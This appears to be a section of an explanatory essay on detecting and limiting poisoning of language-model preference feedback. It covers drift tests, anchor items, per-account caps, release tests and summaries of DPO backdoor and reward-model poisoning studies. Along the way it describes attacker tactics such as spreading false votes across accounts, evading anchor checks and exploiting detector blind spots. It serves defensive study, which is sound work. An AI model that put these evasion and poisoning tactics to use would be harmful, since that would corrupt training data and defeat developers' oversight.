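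Anchor items give the developer more evidence for updating the baseline. A panel of judges compares the same pairs of answers every few months, with the same instructions. If the panel keeps the same members, a shift larger than their ordinary inconsistency means their judgments have changed. If ordinary votes shift by 4 points while a representative panel shifts by 1 point on similar items, the remaining shift of about 3 points would come from new users, new answers or an attack.

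This is a more systematic version of a check that Mou and colleagues made. They ruled out harder images as the cause of falling accuracy because other annotators remained accurate on the same images. Those images had correct labels, but on questions of taste the panel can only provide a comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose labels change over time.

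Anchor items need many judgments to match the sensitivity of CUSUM. Suppose half of the panel favours each answer in a pair, and everyone picks their favourite 80% of the time. For a shift of 2.25 percentage points to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 2,500 judgments per round if the same people judge the same pairs both times, or about 4,000 if each round uses different people. Each member of a 100-person panel would have to make at least 25 judgments per round for one topic, so few developers could cover every topic this way.

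Familiarity can also distort the results, because people who remember a pair may repeat their earlier choice even if their preference has changed. Longer intervals and a larger pool of items reduce this problem but delay the measurement.

The items also age. An answer about a workplace policy becomes wrong when the policy changes, and prose that impressed people two years ago may seem clumsy beside newer models' answers. The developer can replace such items, but should first have the panel judge the old and new items together for a few rounds. Otherwise, changing the items can look like drift.

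Anchor items also don't directly measure the opinions of people outside the panel. Jha found that crowd workers and experts sometimes preferred opposite answers, so users' opinions could change while those of a paid panel stayed the same. The developer might then mistake an honest change among users for a suspicious one. Recruiting the panel from current users would reduce this difference, but it could also let an attacker join the panel.

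If an attacker can recognize the anchor items, they can judge those honestly and vote falsely on everything else. Repeated wording makes the items easier to recognize. The developer can hide anchor items among ordinary comparisons and keep them out of public datasets. The developer should also keep them out of the training data, because votes on anchor items would otherwise influence the answers that those items are meant to help monitor.

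## Telling an attack from honest change, and limiting the damage

An alarm from a drift test tells a developer that the votes have changed. The developer then has to decide whether to follow the change or resist it, and the test can't settle that. The argument is short:

1. The result of a drift test depends only on how the votes in one period differ from the votes in another.
2. An attacker can add votes that produce the same difference as some honest change would.
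3. A drift test alone therefore cannot show that a change is an attack.

By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{honest change})}.$$

If both causes produce the same votes, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. When the preference for the short answer fell from 65% to 45% in the earlier example, an influx of false votes was one of three causes that fitted the data equally well. A developer who believed before the alarm that 1 in 20 such falls is an attack should still put the chance at 1 in 20 after it. Collecting more votes would make the developer surer that the preference had fallen, but wouldn't help identify the cause.

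The first premise is true of any test that uses only the votes. But a developer usually also knows which account cast each vote, when, and on what topic. The second premise then depends on how hard it is for the attacker to resemble honest people in all these respects at once.

### Accounts, timing, topics and trusted raters

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from noise by what the adversary controls. A poisoner chooses which examples to target, within a limited budget. Under noise, the adversary has no set budget but can tamper only when a random process allows it. A limited budget and chosen targets both tend to leave traces.

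Suppose an attacker needs 90 false votes a week on a topic that attracts 2% of all votes, and a typical user casts five votes a week. If one account cast all 90, sorting accounts by activity would reveal it. If the attacker spread the votes across 18 accounts, each would vote at an ordinary rate, but only on this topic. To match the ordinary mix of topics as well, the attacker would have to cast 4,500 votes a week from 900 accounts. Checks that are easy to evade separately can therefore be much harder to evade together. However, the attacker could still use only 18 accounts by having them pose as specialists. If the topic were medicines, for example, they could pose as pharmacists, since real pharmacists also vote mostly on medicines.

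Shared timing can also reveal coordination without showing that the feedback is invalid. Bursztein recounts how a gambling syndicate from MIT bought a huge number of tickets in a Massachusetts lottery, three weeks before the draw that other groups were waiting for. The lottery's operators noticed because the purchases came suddenly and from very few shops, but the coordination didn't make the tickets invalid. Timing is also less useful for detecting a gradual attacker, who has less reason to act in a burst.

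Disagreement with trusted raters on anchor items is most informative when the items have a right answer. If several accounts prefer a false statement about a medicine's dose, the developer can disregard those votes whether the voters are lying or mistaken.

| Evidence | Possible honest explanation | How an attacker can avoid leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| A few accounts cast most of the unusual votes | Some people vote far more than others | Use more accounts |
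| The votes arrive together | A news story or a new feature | Spread the votes out |
| The change affects one narrow topic | Specialists, or a real event such as a drug recall | Cast many more votes on other topics |
| The voters disagree with trusted raters on anchor items | The voters have different tastes or newer information | Vote honestly on anything that resembles an anchor item |

To illustrate how such evidence combines, suppose that 5% of changes are attacks, and that 60% of attacks but only 3% of honest changes come mainly from accounts less than a month old. Finding that a change comes mainly from such accounts multiplies the odds of an attack by 20, which raises the probability from 5% to 51%. If shared timing multiplied the odds by another 5, the probability would reach 84%. But this second step assumes that the two clues are independent among honest changes, and a news story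 can bring in new users and make them vote on the same day. The factor of 20 also shrinks once attackers learn about the check and start buying older accounts.

Even good evidence of coordination doesn't establish who is responsible or why. Bursztein describes how a group of users on the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down CNN's app in two app stores. Any one of those ratings looks the same as one from a customer whose app keeps crashing. He also warns against blaming whoever benefits, because attackers sometimes promote legitimate content to hide their activity or to get an innocent person punished.

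### Adversarial concept drift

Data stream researchers have studied this problem without reference to language models. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, argue that existing detectors can't distinguish real drift from drift an attacker has created. These detectors measure how much new data differ from old data but don't examine what the new data contain.

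They describe two kinds of attack. An instance-based attack scatters individual false records through the stream, which is unlikely to trigger an alarm but can distort how the learner adapts to real change. A concept-based attack adds false records that are consistent with each other, as if they came from a genuine new source. In preference data, this would look like a new community with its own taste. Methods that look for isolated outliers will miss it, and it can trigger false alarms.

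An attacker can also use false data to stop a learner from following an honest change. If the honest preference for the short answer falls from 65% to 45%, an attacker who always votes for the short answer needs about 9% of the votes to hold the pooled result at 50%. The developer then measures a fall of 15 points instead of 20. Hiding the fall completely would take about 36% of the votes.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data. It reports drift when new batches become harder to reconstruct and the earlier trend doesn't help predict the change. Two additions limit the influence of suspect records. One scales down extreme values during training, and the other switches off inputs that look corrupted.

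They tested it on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, after adding the attacks themselves. For instance-based attacks, they changed 5% to 25% of the labels at random. For concept-based attacks, they inserted between 10 and 100 artificial groups of 250 records. As the share of changed labels grew, the learner's accuracy with five existing detectors fell in many cases almost to guessing. With the new detector, it never dropped sharply, even at 25%. (The paper's summary score is harder to interpret. According to its printed formula, lower values mean more robustness, but the tables treat higher values as better.)

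This is good evidence that a detector can tolerate corrupted data, but it does little to show that the detector can recognize an attack. Randomly changed labels resemble noise more than a planned attack, and Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish the two. They also didn't design the artificial groups to imitate an honest change in the same stream. False votes that resemble honest ones would be just as easy to reconstruct. Korycki and Krawczyk expect real drift to become more pronounced over time, and attacks to come and go and make up a small part of the data. But gradual poisoning also becomes more pronounced over time, so growth doesn't distinguish it from real drift.

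Alarms can also fail to coincide with an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for networks of connected devices, used a detector that tracks the spacing between a classifier's errors. When the researchers reversed labels, the detector's alarms did not clearly overlap with the altered records. The paper warns against treating drift as proof of poisoning. A developer who deleted only the data around each alarm could therefore delete honest records and keep false ones.

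### Attacks on the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can look for changes it misses. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes escape detectors that compare two windows of data. They first assumed unlimited data, so random variation could not mask a change.

A detector that compares two neighbouring windows of length $l$, moving both forward continuously, misses every pattern that repeats with period $l$, because both windows always contain one full cycle. A detector with a fixed reference window misses patterns that repeat with period $l$ after the reference period and have the same average as the reference. If the reference window keeps growing, the detector misses only changes inside the initial reference period, and only if the data afterwards stay constant at that period's average.

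Their experiments matched the theory almost perfectly. Each stream had 1,000 data points, and the detector's current window had 100. With a reference window of 100 points, the detector missed a periodic change. In most of the 500 runs, the smallest p-value in the stream was between 0.28 and 0.63. With a reference window of 150 points, the detector found the same change with a p-value of 0.00. Running several detectors with different windows is a defence that takes little computation, because a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it.

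Steady trends fall outside these blind spots. With unlimited data, comparing neighbouring weeks would reveal even a rise of a quarter of a point. The slow attack in the last section went undetected because 2,000 votes a week are too few for that comparison, so slightly changing the window's length would not have exposed it.

A detector's blind spots can also be useful when they hide normal variation. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network where demand varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. A detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, whereas one with one-week windows mainly detected the leak. Similarly, a developer whose weekend users differ from weekday users should compare whole weeks of feedback.

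Some systems train on whatever their drift detector selects, which gives attackers another way to poison the training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a classifier that separates malicious programs from harmless ones. The detector picks the programs that differ most from the training data, up to 500 in most of their experiments. Analysts label them, and the developer adds them to the next training set. An attacker can upload harmless programs that contain a hidden pattern. If the detector picks them, the analysts correctly label them harmless, and the retrained classifier may learn to treat the pattern as a sign of safety. The attacker can then add the pattern to malicious programs.

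This attack needs no false labels, and the detector helps it by selecting unusual programs for training. The researchers also found that some attacks fooled the classifier but not the detector, so fooling both can be harder. In their poisoning tests, every program added to the training set came from the attacker, so the tests don't show how well the attack would work if honest programs were added too. A developer who collects extra judgments on unusual prompts runs a similar risk if attackers can submit many such prompts.

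An attacker may even want to trigger the alarm if it makes the system discard old data, as ADWIN does. Suppose a developer has 100 weeks of honest votes on a topic, 2,000 a week and evenly split, and an attacker adds 200 false votes for one answer in the last week. That answer's share of the week's votes rises to 54.5%, more than four standard errors above the baseline, so a simple test will detect the change. If the system then discards everything before that week, the false votes rise from 0.1% to 9% of the training data.

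### Searching for poisoned records

A developer can also look for suspicious records in the finished dataset, rather than monitor changes over time. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this on poisoned preference data in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* They used about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. In the main attack, a backdoor, they added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected answers, so that a model trained on the data would give harmful answers when it saw the trigger.

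The researchers trained a model on clean data, then poisoned the pairs where it most strongly preferred the right answer. When they poisoned 0.5% of the dataset this way, or about 212 records, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from a Llama 2 model trained for five passes over the data at 3.4 out of 5. The rating was 2.3 when they poisoned the same number of random records. Random selection needed about 4% to 5% of the data to have an effect comparable to the targeted attack.

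The researchers then tried defences that mostly came from image classification:

- One method looks for poisoned records that stand apart in the model's internal representation of the data. They did not stand apart, even when they made up 5% of the dataset.
- Another groups records by how they would change the model's parameters. The only groups that consisted mostly of poison contained one to five records.
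- Removing the tenth of the records that the model fitted worst missed most of the poison.
- Removing the records that the model fitted best caught about 60% of the carefully selected poison, but little of the randomly selected poison or of the poison selected by a third method.

Removing 60% of the poison is better than it first appears, but still not enough. If poison makes up 5% of the data, 2% remains, which is four times the amount the researchers report as sufficient for an attack. If the filter removed a tenth of all records, about 70% of those were honest.

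These results show that several existing filters fail, but they don't rule out a filter that works. The attacker also had much more access than a voter has, and could alter prompts, reverse other people's choices and train a clean model on the dataset. Without a trigger, the attack needed to corrupt as much as 25% of the data, even when the attacker selected the records carefully. None of the filters used information about who had supplied each record, which is the information most likely to reveal an attacker with a limited number of accounts.

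### Limiting what one account can do

Because intent is hard to establish, some of the most useful defences work without knowing it. Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. A developer can cap the number of examples from each user, or give each further example from the same user less weight.

The earlier attack on a rarely discussed medicine illustrates the effect. There were 100 honest votes, evenly split, and 500 false votes for one answer. Suppose the honest votes came from 100 people and the false ones from five accounts:

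| Rule | Weight of the false votes | Pooled preference for the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 500 | 91.7% |
| At most three votes per account on a topic | 15 | 56.5% |
| Each further vote from an account counts half as much as the one before | About 10 | 54.5% |

Under the halving rule, no account can have more influence than two full votes, however often it votes. A limit on each account applies equally to old and new votes, unlike the age discount in NS-DPO.

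To limit a gradual attack, a cap on each account's votes has to cover all the data used in a training run. If five accounts cast a total of 500 votes over 50 weeks, each votes only twice a week, so a weekly cap of three would remove nothing. Even with a cap over the whole run, under the same idealized assumptions as before, a 56.5% preference for the attacker's answer would lead the optimized model to give that answer 93% of the time.

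Caps also mean that an attacker needs more accounts. With a limit of three votes per account, 167 accounts could restore the original 500 votes. Bursztein says limits on activity are a major reason that black markets in accounts exist. He therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as an account's reputation and unusual behaviour, so that an attacker has to pass every check. It is also harder for attackers to refine an attack if they learn little about the result and learn it late. That is difficult to arrange with a public chatbot, because anyone can ask the new model a question and see what has changed.

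### Tests before release

Bursztein also recommends comparing each newly trained classifier with the previous one. A developer can run both on the same traffic without showing users the new results, give the new version to a small fraction of users, or test it on past data. For a chatbot, the developer would give the new and previous models the same prompts and look for unexpected differences.

Comparing each model only with the previous version has the same weakness as a moving baseline. An attacker who shifts a behaviour by 2 points with each retraining will never exceed a limit of 5 points between consecutive versions, but will exceed the same limit on the difference from the original model at the third retraining. Developers therefore need to keep an old model to compare against, even though some of the differences will be improvements they intended.

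Another safeguard is what Bursztein calls a golden dataset, a curated set of normal content and known attacks that a classifier must handle correctly before it is deployed. A chatbot's set could include factual questions, requests for secure code and prompts that invite flattery. Items with stable right answers work best, because a fixed set would also block honest change on questions of taste.

General test scores can miss poisoning. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues added preference pairs that favoured answers mentioning a target, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, positively or negatively. On one of their two datasets, a clean reward model picked the better of two ordinary answers 71.8% of the time, and the poisoned models averaged the same, so a release test on ordinary comparisons would not have detected the poisoning. But when the choice was between an answer with the planted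 mention and the originally preferred answer, the poisoned models picked the planted one 88% of the time, compared with 22% for the clean model.

A test set needs enough questions on the attacker's topic. If a planted falsehood appears in 5% of a model's answers on a topic, 50 questions on that topic give a 92% chance of seeing it at least once, but five questions give only a 23% chance. At 50 questions per topic, covering 10,000 topics would require a person or program to judge half a million answers. It makes sense to start with topics where a wrong answer is dangerous or where an attacker would have something to gain.

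### Separating the data for different stages

In Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack, the poisoned data entered training twice. The language model imitated the planted answers during supervised fine-tuning, and the reward model learned to prefer them. In later rounds, the language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and the developer trained the language model on the chosen answers.

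To test the effect of poisoning only the language model's data, the researchers had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's answers. After supervised fine-tuning and one further round, the clean reward model seldom picked an answer with the planted mention, even though such answers were available and the poisoned reward model preferred them. The researchers suggest using different sources for the language model's data and the reward model's data, or at least a trusted source for the latter.

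The test supports this only partly. The researchers did not train the next language model on the clean reward model's choices, so they simulated one selection rather than the whole process. Once most of the 32 answers mentioned the target, the clean reward model also picked answers that did, since there was often little else to choose from. Separation would therefore have to take effect before the behaviour became common.

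It also helps less against someone who can only vote. Votes may go straight to the reward model, and the language model may already produce the answer that the attacker wants to reward. In the experiments, the attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model mentioned the target in the desired way in more than 5.3% of its answers. The researchers infer that poisoning only the reward model could succeed if a clean language model already mentioned the target that way as often. A developer who uses DPO can still separate the examples for imitation from the preference pairs, but can't use an independent reward model to check the result during training.

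### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

All these measures could fail against an attacker who watches the model and adjusts the attack. Bose and colleagues look for a certificate, which is a proof that no attacker of a specified kind can cause more than a given amount of harm.

In this setting, a learner with parameters $\theta_t$ receives one data point $z_t$ at a time and updates by a fixed rule, $\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, z_t)$. With probability $\varepsilon$, the attacker chooses the data point from a permitted set $\mathcal{A}$, knowing everything the learner has done up to then. Otherwise, the point is honest. The attacker wants to maximize the long-run average of a measure of harm, $\ell(\theta)$.

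This is a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Here the learner's parameters are the state and the false data point is the action. Checking every possible strategy is not feasible, but there is a way round it. Choose any function $\lambda(\theta)$ that assigns a number to each state. If $\theta'$ is the state after the next step, the attacker's long-run average harm is at most

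$$\sup_{\theta,\; z \in \mathcal{A}} \; \Big\{ E\big[\lambda(\theta') \mid \theta, z\big] - \lambda(\theta) + \ell(\theta) \Big\}.$$

In the long run, the average of $\lambda$ is the same before and after a step, so the first two terms cancel and only the average harm remains. This average can't exceed the largest value of the whole sum, which the formula calculates. Every choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, but some are much closer to the truth than others. Mathematicians call this a dual bound because it comes from the dual of the linear program that describes the attacker's best strategy.

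The simplest case is a learner that estimates an average with the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta z_t.$$

Setting $\eta = 1-\gamma$ gives the same discounting of old data as before. Bose and colleagues measure harm by the squared distance between the estimate and the true average, and require false data points to stay within a set distance of that average. If $\lambda$ is a quadratic function, finding the best bound becomes a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve reliably.

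A calculation for votes, which is an illustration and not one of their results, shows how this works. Suppose honest people are evenly divided between two answers, and let $x$ be the error in the learner's estimate. Each vote lies half a unit above or below the true average of 0.5. With $\lambda = a x^2$ and an attacker who always pushes the estimate further from the truth, the expression in braces becomes

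$$-\big[a\eta(2-\eta)-1\big]x^2 + a\eta(1-\eta)\varepsilon\,|x| + \frac{a\eta^2}{4}.$$

If $a$ is large enough, this has a maximum. For a memory of 1,000 votes ($\eta = 0.001$) and an attacker who supplies 5% of them, the best choice is $a \approx 873$, and the maximum is 0.00086. Its square root is 0.029, so no strategy can produce a typical long-run error of more than 2.9 percentage points. An attacker who votes the same way every time achieves 2.7 points, so adapting hardly helps in this case. Without an attacker, random variation would cause an error of 1.1 points.

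Bose and colleagues also propose adding random noise to every update as a defence. They tune the noise's size and direction on similar problems, and report that it greatly reduced the error in simulations. This result is hard to reconcile with their update rule, because against a worst-case attacker, independent noise with an average of zero can only increase the expected squared error of an estimate made with such a rule.

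The method also extends to linear classifiers, where the learner can penalize large parameters. In tests on pairs of images where the attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the data, three kinds of simulated attack always did less harm than the certified limit.

They then applied the method to HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. BERT, an older language model, converted each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. The reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, and training changed only the weights. When the learning rate and penalty were poorly chosen, both the certificates and the simulated attacks indicated that the reward model was vulnerable. Better settings gave lower certificates, so a developer could use the certificate to choose safer settings before an attack happens.

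These guarantees cover simple learners, not the training of a full language model, and the researchers leave deep learning to future work. The theory also assumes that the distribution of honest data stays the same. Its limits on what an attacker can do to a learner that forgets old data therefore don't apply while honest preferences are changing, even though such change is the reason for forgetting. As with the limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$, the relevant share is the attacker's share of votes on the targeted topic, not of all votes.

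### Minorities and early adopters

The strongest objection to these defences is that they may suppress honest people's feedback. Twenty speakers of a small language might provide nearly all the feedback in it, and they would look like a coordinated group with a narrow interest. Early adopters of a new programming tool will prefer answers that most users still consider wrong. More generally, Korycki and Krawczyk acknowledge that a record that looks adversarial today may turn out to be valid once the distribution has changed.

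Removing outliers is the greater danger. If 95% of users prefer one answer and 5% honestly prefer another, a filter that deletes the minority's votes produces a unanimous result. Repeating this every month would mean the minority's share could never visibly grow. After a few rounds, the developer might cite the cleaned data as proof that nobody held the other view.

Caps are less harmful because they don't depend on what people vote for. They can protect minorities from a few very active members of the majority, but they hurt small groups whose members each vote a lot. With a cap of three votes each, the 20 speakers would have 60 votes in total, perhaps too few to teach the model anything about their language. A developer could raise the cap for people whose accounts have a long history or who agree to verify their identity. That would help established communities more than newcomers, and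 verification can be risky for people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

The developer could also delay unusual votes instead of deleting them, keeping them out of training while a panel judges the same answers. A fair panel has to include people who know the language or the tool, since a general panel would probably repeat the majority's opinion. Early adopters would wait longer for the model to reflect their views, but false votes would also take longer to have any effect.

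Developers can handle some disagreements without choosing one preference for everyone. If the model can take the user's language, profession or stated preference into account, the developer can train it to follow a minority's preference in that context without changing everyone else's answers. An attacker who imitated the minority could then mislead the model only in that context. But the minority would be more exposed, because each context would have fewer honest votes, so the same number of false votes would make up a larger share.
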